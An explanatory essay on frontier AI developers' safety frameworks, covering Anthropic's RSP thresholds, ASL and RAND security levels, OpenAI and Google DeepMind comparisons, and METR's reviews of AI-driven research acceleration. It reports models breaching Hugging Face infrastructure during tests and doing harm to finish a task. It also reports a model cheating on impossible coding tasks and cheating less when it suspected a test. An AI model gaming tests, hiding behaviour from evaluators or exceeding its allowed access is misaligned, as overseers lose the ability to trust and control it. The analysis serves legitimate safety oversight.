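The main defence of short lists is that focusing on a few threats gets work done and that the results carry over to other threats. The OpenAI incident supports the second claim. OpenAI had built effective protections for its customers but had not switched them on for its tests. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software used in its public products, it found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

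OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied the incident by then, so the result is uncomfortably close to training on the test set. The company seems aware of this problem, since it says that future incidents may look different and that it wants techniques that work against unforeseen ones.

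Focusing on a few threats has not always ensured that the safeguards against them were applied. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Biological weapons had been on Anthropic's list from the beginning and had the most developed safeguards of any threat. This counts against the idea that listing a threat is enough, but it doesn't much help critics who want a longer list, because the same staff would have had more to keep track of.

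Anthropic's treatment of hacking is a better answer to the objection. The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic has tested hacking ability since February 2025, and it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of what that model could do. So a company will sometimes put a lot of effort into a threat that its policy does not list. A slow concentration of power probably would not get the same treatment, because hacking is easier to test than most other dangers, and customers and governments already care about it.

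Companies also reply that they can add categories, and they have. Anthropic added AI research in version 2.0 of the RSP. When OpenAI introduced its research categories in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the stronger emphasis on autonomous replication and evading safeguards. But companies tend to revise their policies after something has happened. A few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, although Astra's hacking ability was another reason. Axios noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

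The commenter who wrote about the test set predicted roughly this. Adding categories later is good enough only when a threat first causes a small incident rather than a catastrophe. OpenAI now describes the breach as such an incident, calling it a "warning shot".

Looking for unknown threats in advance is difficult. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a process for identifying categories of risk not yet recognised. The 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the existing categories and for updates when OpenAI learns something significant. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures inevitably appear only once people use a model. In her method, AI systems study users' responses to detect that a model has done something wrong and work out what. This could find mistakes that no tester had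 imagined, but only after the model had made them with a real user.

Other documents do cover other harms, but often thinly. OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will generally work better than testing beforehand. Without tiers, no test result would automatically block a release. The governance framework does add to the Preparedness Framework on loss of control, because it sets tiers for that risk and OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

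The best reply to the original charge is that version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP made misalignment in high-stakes settings a threat in its own right. Anthropic defines this threat fairly broadly, to include both a model that persistently pursues dangerous goals and one that makes an innocent mistake in a particularly high-stakes situation. Events that did not quite fit the category have also influenced Anthropic's rating of this risk. When the company raised the rating in August 2026, it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

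The right category for Anthropic's own incidents was not obvious at first. On July 30, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, it had added two alignment problems to its explanation: its models had reasoned their way to beliefs that suited the task, and they had been willing to do harm to finish it.

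## How a threat becomes a capability threshold with safeguards attached

After a company lists a threat, its staff must decide how capable a model has to be before the ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. Anthropic usually states this threshold in a sentence or two, but each definition rests on a good deal of reasoning about attackers and some guesswork.

### The two weapons thresholds

The two chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's RSP 3.4 have the same parts.

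| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What they lack | Specialist knowledge, though the policy leaves this implicit | One of the world's few hundred leading specialists |
| What the model supplies | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substitute for the specialist, so that the team can get all the way from design to use |
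| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Point of comparison | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The known-weapons threshold matters because so many people have a science degree. Anthropic reasoned in RSP 2.2, which had a very similar threshold, that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The new-weapons threshold involves far fewer people, but they could make something nobody has prepared for. A model that explained published science well to beginners might cross the known-weapons threshold but be no help to a team of PhDs trying to make a new weapon.

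Both thresholds assume that a lack of expertise holds attackers back. Anthropic says this explicitly for new weapons, calling scarce human expertise the primary barrier. If the main barrier were instead equipment or practical skill, the team would still fail even if the model supplied all of the specialist's knowledge. Anthropic partly allows for this by requiring that the team be able to complete the whole process with the model's help. A model that solves the design problem does not meet the threshold if the team still cannot complete a later stage.

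Anthropic also does not say whether "significantly help" refers to the ratio or the difference between the chances of success with and without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices attempt an attack. A model that raises each novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes them ten times as likely to succeed, but adds only 0.09 expected successful attacks. A model that raises the chance from 10% to 20% only doubles it, but adds 10 expected successful attacks. The threshold also omits the number of people who would try.

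RSP 2.2 was more precise about some of this. In an appendix, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no initial specialist expertise. The known-weapons row in RSP 3.4 includes none of these details, although an attacker with a month needs much more help than one with a year.

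RSP 2.2 defined its weapons threshold inconsistently. In the main table, a model met the definition if it helped people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the appendix, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them was enough, so a model that helped only with deployment would meet the appendix's definition but not the table's.

Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The secrecy is reasonable, since the list might help an attacker, but it means the published sentence was only a summary of what Anthropic was looking for.

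### The AI research threshold

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its research staff, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

The models would count as a replacement only if they could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, for no more than five times what those staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that did the same work for $5 billion would still qualify. Anthropic does not explain why it chose this factor, but models tend to get cheaper to run, so one that is somewhat too expensive today may not be for long.

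Full replacement is a very demanding test. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction, with humans still supervising. A model could do nearly all of the staff's work and speed up research enormously without replacing everyone, which is presumably why Anthropic has a separate test for acceleration. That test has several conditions:

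- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities, taken together, to improve at double the normal rate.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest sustained progress, over at least three generations of models, that the company has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
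- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### Why double the rate means 81×

Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power to train their models, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The "effective" scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so models improve about as much as they would have with 9 times the computing power and no better algorithms.

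After two normal years, the factor is 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate means making that much progress in one year, so it requires an effective scale-up of about 81×.

This kind of progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly multiplier of 9 instead of doubling it to 18. If normal progress multiplies effective scale by *g* each year, progress at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power of *r*. A year of 18× growth would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal, because 9 to the power of 1.32 is about 18.

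The same arithmetic shows roughly how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power kept growing at 3× a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to bring the total to 81×. That much algorithmic progress normally takes three years.

The multiple depends heavily on the baseline. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35× a year, partly because it also counted improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training. Squaring 35 gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×.

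### Faster researchers and faster progress

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of researchers' work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If the researchers work twice as fast, the project takes 7.5 weeks, which is only 1.33 times as fast. If they work twelve times as fast, it takes about 5.4 weeks, which is still less than double the original speed, because the experiments take as long as before. Researchers may also run short of good ideas, having tried the most promising ones first.

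METR found such a gap when it studied Anthropic in autumn 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews and could easily be too high, though even half of it would be far above 1.9.

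CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR also estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but cautioned that this figure was uncertain. Under Anthropic's definition, 80% would be more than enough, since automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause.

The threshold is less sharp than its numbers make it look. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, as Zinner reports. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in mid-July. By November METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that it had, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating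 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Counting expected progress lets Anthropic act sooner, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But outsiders then have to rely on the company's forecasts. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### ASL-2 and ASL-3

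Under RSP 2.2, a model that crossed a threshold needed the safeguards of a higher AI Safety Level. Anthropic had worked out two levels in detail, each with a deployment standard and a security standard.

| | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Reduce misuse: enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests, detect abuse automatically, and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks | Probably stop most opportunistic attackers: review suppliers, train staff, control access to offices and systems, and restrict where copies of the weights may go |
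| ASL-3 | Withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability: add several layers of defence, have experts attack them, and fix any breach quickly | Protect the weights strongly against most attackers: monitor access, lay traps, commission independent tests, and assign roughly 5–10% of employees to security and related work |

In October 2024, Anthropic described the layers of safeguards it planned for ASL-3 deployment. Access controls would determine which safeguards applied to which users. Classifiers would check each request, and the answer as the model wrote it, so that they could stop the answer partway through. In a slower monitoring step, a model that needed little compute would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to resist them.

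If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their failures were independent, only one in a thousand would get past all of them. But a trick that fools one classifier has a good chance of fooling the next, so the real share is probably higher.

RSP 2.2 had no pass mark for these defences. It required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but did not specify how many hours testers should spend trying. Anthropic argued that a sensible pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly staff could respond to a jailbreak. It also noted that a model with published weights might never pass, because users could easily remove the safeguards.

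The ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover attacks by states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. From May 2025 it also excluded attacks by employees who had access to the systems that handle the model weights, or could request it.

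Anthropic justified this last exclusion by its threat model for weapons, in which the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely than theft to cause this. That seems right, but one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model.

Different thresholds required different safeguards. The novice weapons threshold in RSP 2.2 required both ASL-3 standards. A model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required only the security standard, plus a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic said the main danger from such a model was sabotage inside the company rather than theft, so the written case was probably more important than the security standard.

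If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If it could not do that either, it promised to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company met the ASL-3 security standard.

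### RAND's security levels

Neither ASL standard would keep out a state that was determined to steal a model. For that level of protection, companies usually refer to a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
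- SL4: the routine operations of the leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The same state could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but the levels differ in how much money, time and skill it is willing to spend on stealing one company's weights. According to GovAI, Karnofsky says security as strong as SL5 is not currently possible.

ASL and SL numbers come from separate scales, so a company with ASL-3 protections does not automatically have SL3 security. However, GovAI equates SL4 with the ASL-4 security standard in earlier versions of the RSP.

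### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw their lines

OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover much the same threats. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help for people with basic training | High: meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
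| New weapons | A substitute for a leading specialist | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could carry out the whole process without people | No separate level |
| Partly automated AI research | No separate threshold | High: the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
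| Fully automated or much faster AI research | Replacement of the research staff, or double the rate of progress | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A model that can do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. For AI research, its High level is close to the productivity measure that Anthropic rejected. Its Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. AI that tripled a company's rate of progress could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

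Google DeepMind treats faster research and automated research as separate levels so it can attach different protections to them. It recommends security at about SL3 for the first sign of substantial acceleration, SL4 for full automation, and only SL2 for the weapons level. Google DeepMind has also argued that one company's security is worth much less if other companies do not match it, since a thief can target the company with the weakest security. A similar argument is central to version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP.

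### Two columns of safeguards

Since version 3.0, the RSP has listed two sets of safeguards next to each threshold. One is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other is what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
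| New weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Make the same kind of argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
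| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess alignment systematically, improve jailbreak testing, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments about state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations it makes to the whole industry for known weapons and for misalignment. It makes no such prediction for the other two thresholds, where it recommends measures that include security near SL4. Its plan for new weapons requires only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard was not designed to stop a state that targets the company.

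In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic describes the recommendations as what safety would require, so by its own account anything less is not enough. Anthropic answers that one careful company cannot make the world safe, and might make it less safe by falling behind. That addresses the charge of inconsistency but does not reduce the remaining risk.

GovAI points out that Anthropic also now begins with a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Under the old RSP, it began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less.

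An appendix sets out when this would happen. If Anthropic clearly leads with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall level of protection. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development.

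In an essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would stop anyone from training or releasing models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The older RSP 2.2 had imposed a similar rule on Anthropic alone.

### When Anthropic met the research threshold

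Anthropic finished one part of its plan before announcing in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April to September, in which outsiders attacked the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as October 6, almost three months ahead of the target.

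Other consequences were less clear. The RSP requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic had not based its announcement on any one model, so it is hard to say which models, if any, count as "highly capable". Anthropic said in the filing it was still evaluating the implications. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against the RSP.

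Anthropic also adopted a safeguard that is not in that row of the RSP. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, Scripps News reported at the end of November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Why Anthropic set the ASLs aside

In Appendix B of RSP 3.4, Anthropic explains that it still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe its current protections, which is why "ASL-3" appears in its plans for weapons risks. It no longer uses them to specify protections for future models because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

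Anthropic originally committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete groups. For instance, a model might need far better protection against theft but only slightly better protection against misuse.

A list has the advantage that an outsider can check it. Anyone with access to the company's records could find out whether 5% of its employees worked on security. A "strong argument" can take account of new attacks and defences, but people may disagree about whether it is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

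## How a model is tested against a threshold

Most tests in these policies can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but very few can show that it is dangerous. This mattered little while models failed the tests. Once models began to pass, developers needed slower and more expensive studies, and their decisions depended more on the judgement of a few people.

### From quick tests to a decision

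Anthropic set out its testing procedure in detail in RSP 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this description if its results on automated tests had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would predict, or if six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it could not measure them directly.

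A notably more capable model went through a full assessment, which Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month. Its staff had to:

- map the most likely and most damaging threats, and argue that they had not missed one that carried substantial risk;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score was not due to a badly designed test;
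- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get enough useful help from the model;
- forecast, informally, how much the results would improve before the next round.

The tests vary a lot in cost. In an automated test, software gives the model questions or tasks and marks the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. An uplift trial gives some human participants access to the model and compares how well they do with how well others do without it.

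Uplift trials measure what the threshold describes more directly than other tests do, but they need many participants to give a clear result. In a hypothetical trial, 2 of 10 people complete a task using only the internet, and 5 of another 10 complete it with the model's help. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 70. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to a gain of about 17 to 43 points. Recruiting and supervising 200 people takes a long time, especially if the task is laboratory work.

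Anthropic still uses all these methods for biology. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model in 2026, covers expert red-teaming, automated tests for both weapons thresholds, and two uplift trials, one based on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario.

Under RSP 2.2, the staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough, as they still do. Anthropic also asked internal and outside experts for comments, mainly to improve its methods for the next assessment. It said only that it would "likely" ask them before the decision when the stakes were high.

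### Ruling a threshold out

RSP 2.2 let Anthropic keep the ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it, adopt the ASL-3 safeguards, and test the model again to make sure it did not need ASL-4.

Rule-out tests are practical because they can use tasks much easier than the dangerous one. To rule out automated AI research, for example, Anthropic planned to test whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since a model that fails at these could not replace a researcher.

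Failing a test shows that a model is below the threshold, but passing does not show that the model has reached it, just as passing an anatomy exam does not make a medical student a surgeon. Anthropic seems to have expected this difficulty, since it warned in a footnote to RSP 2.2 that there might be a "substantial period" in which it could neither demonstrate that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out.

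### Getting the model's best performance

A rule-out test is only convincing if the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed, a process called elicitation. Anthropic's policy was to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal it, so the company tested versions without the safety training that teaches a model to refuse. Its staff also had to consider what attackers could achieve with expert prompting, fine-tuning, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages.

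Even a simple technique can make a big difference to a test result. One example is what testers call best-of-N, which means making several attempts and picking the best. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, it will usually fail a test that allows only one. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a correct answer has about an 88% chance of getting one, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

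Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests under the first RSP had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. It had also completed its latest tests three days late, partly to improve elicitation. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

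Elicitation also has to allow for progress after the test. People may find better prompts or scaffolding for a released model, and a thief could keep improving a stolen one for months. RSP 2.2 therefore required some margin for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, but conceded that nobody could estimate them well.

### Safety buffers

The first RSP set a sixfold scaling buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had at most a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

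Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning at 100 units. A model at 99 units might pass as safe, but if Anthropic tests again after every fourfold increase, the next test comes at 396 units, before the model reaches 600. The gap between 396 and 600, a factor of about 1.5, allows for better prompting and fine-tuning.

To design such a test, researchers have to know what a model looks like when it is one-sixth of the size at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it did not know this. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish this sixfold buffer, and it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had relied instead on rough predictions and observations.

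Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. That reason is weaker now because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a "capability jump" from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thinks the jump was as large as several ordinary releases combined.

Applying a buffer also requires judgement. When the first RSP came out, one critic asked what Anthropic should do if its researchers thought there was a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase would take a model past a threshold. RSP 2.2 left this to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could limit further training if a model was just below a threshold.

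Developers can always make their tests more sensitive, so another participant in that discussion thought missed warnings were an engineering problem. But a more sensitive test gives its warning earlier, when the model may still be far from dangerous. A company that wants a large buffer has to accept a long period after the warning in which it still does not know how dangerous the model is.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

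Anthropic reached this point in biology with Claude Opus 4, the model that led it to switch on the ASL-3 safeguards. Its models had learned too much biology for the quick tests to show whether they were dangerous. A high score on a virology exam removes one reason for thinking a model is safe, but it doesn't show that a novice could use the model's advice successfully in a laboratory. The novice might still contaminate the samples or fail to notice that a step had gone wrong.

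Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tested more directly whether a model's knowledge helps people do practical laboratory work. In February 2026 Anthropic said the results were still ambiguous. It added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The delay weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. If a trial finds that an old model greatly helps novices, a newer and more capable model without safeguards probably helps them at least as much. If the trial finds little or no help, that is much weaker evidence about the newer model. An ambiguous result, like the one Anthropic reported, doesn't establish whether even the tested model greatly helps novices.

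Researchers could run faster trials by testing people on one stage of the work instead of the whole process, as a trial on virology protocols does. This would help, but they would then have to guess how success at that stage affects the chance of completing a weapon. Cheap tests require even more guesswork about that chance.

The uncertainty now extends to experts as well as novices. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), on attempts to misuse Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its newer models, it wrote, "the evidence is no longer certain", according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic responded by restricting a wide range of biological questions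 that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Records of real use are another source of evidence, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. One user described a project on a mosquito-borne virus as civilian but was writing from a military research facility. Such cases show who is interested in using the models, but not how much the models helped them.

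### The same problem in AI research

The checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks was meant to show that a model had not reached RSP 2.2's threshold of an entry-level researcher, but models soon surpassed it. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours.

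METR's confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could not locate its limit with any precision. Lee also points out that tests like this use self-contained tasks with clear answers. A researcher's job includes deciding what to work on and changing course when a project goes badly, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

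Anthropic still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold had become increasingly difficult for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its automated tests were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for Opus 4.6, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged this evidence inadequate.

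When METR reached that view, it had read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the published report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. So its complaint was probably about the evidence itself, not just about how much Anthropic had published.

Anthropic had treated its inability to rule out the biology threshold as if the model had crossed it, but for the AI research threshold it relied on a subjective judgement that the model had not. This made less practical difference than it sounds, because crossing the AI research threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misalignment. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whatever it decided about the threshold. This was a sensible precaution,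 but it also made it easier to leave open whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 of the RSP replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with the current one, which a model meets if it can either replace the whole research staff or double the rate of progress. Replacing the whole staff is a much harder test to meet, so it was easier to show that a model did not meet it. In June 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 was well below the level of the company's human engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

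The August 2026 Risk Report, which covers models up to July 15, concluded that the risk from automated research was low and that Anthropic had not met either test. Anthropic was less confident than before because its tests were saturating, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

For the replacement test, Anthropic had a new benchmark called CoBench. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's own staff had already solved. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mowshowitz gives these scores from the report:

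| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8% |

All three models are clearly below 85%, but the scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. The comparison should have favoured Mythos 5, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. The difference may be noise, or CoBench may measure something narrower than general research ability. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, so even a score of 85% would not prove that a model could do the rest.

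The acceleration test was much closer, and Anthropic invited METR to check its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

These two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It is most worried about self-reinforcing AI progress that multiplies effective scale by between 1,000 and 10 billion in a year. If effective scale normally grows 9× a year, as in Anthropic's example, that would be roughly 3 to 10 times the normal rate, or 3 to 10 years of normal progress in one year.

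METR spent eleven weeks on its investigation, with access to internal test scores, computing data and surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Its measurement still depended on which models it counted. Using public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

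Identifying the cause was harder still. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's view of what might slow progress also changed several times as it received more detailed information.

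Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Even those who saw all of it were unsure what to conclude, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

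### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. This problem, known as test awareness or evaluation awareness, can lead to sandbagging on tests of ability, but it is more serious for tests of behaviour, because a model that would sabotage its developer's work has a reason to behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

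An experiment in the August report shows how this can happen. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by whatever means it could. The model then often cheated on impossible coding tasks. When researchers presented the same kind of task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test rewarded not cheating. Mowshowitz reports that presenting the task this way made no significant difference to the model before this training. Testers who saw only the tasks presented as tests for cheating would have underestimated how often the model cheated.

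In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the company's assessment of its behaviour. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, but argues that it only partly undermines the results. Mowshowitz is less reassured, because a dangerously misaligned model is the most likely to act on its suspicions. If a model almost always suspected a test, testers could not find out how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

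## The objection that levels and thresholds compress reasoning

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on many threats, how likely each one is, and how well the safeguards work. Critics object that the policies reduce all this to a single label, and that people then argue about the label instead of the danger.

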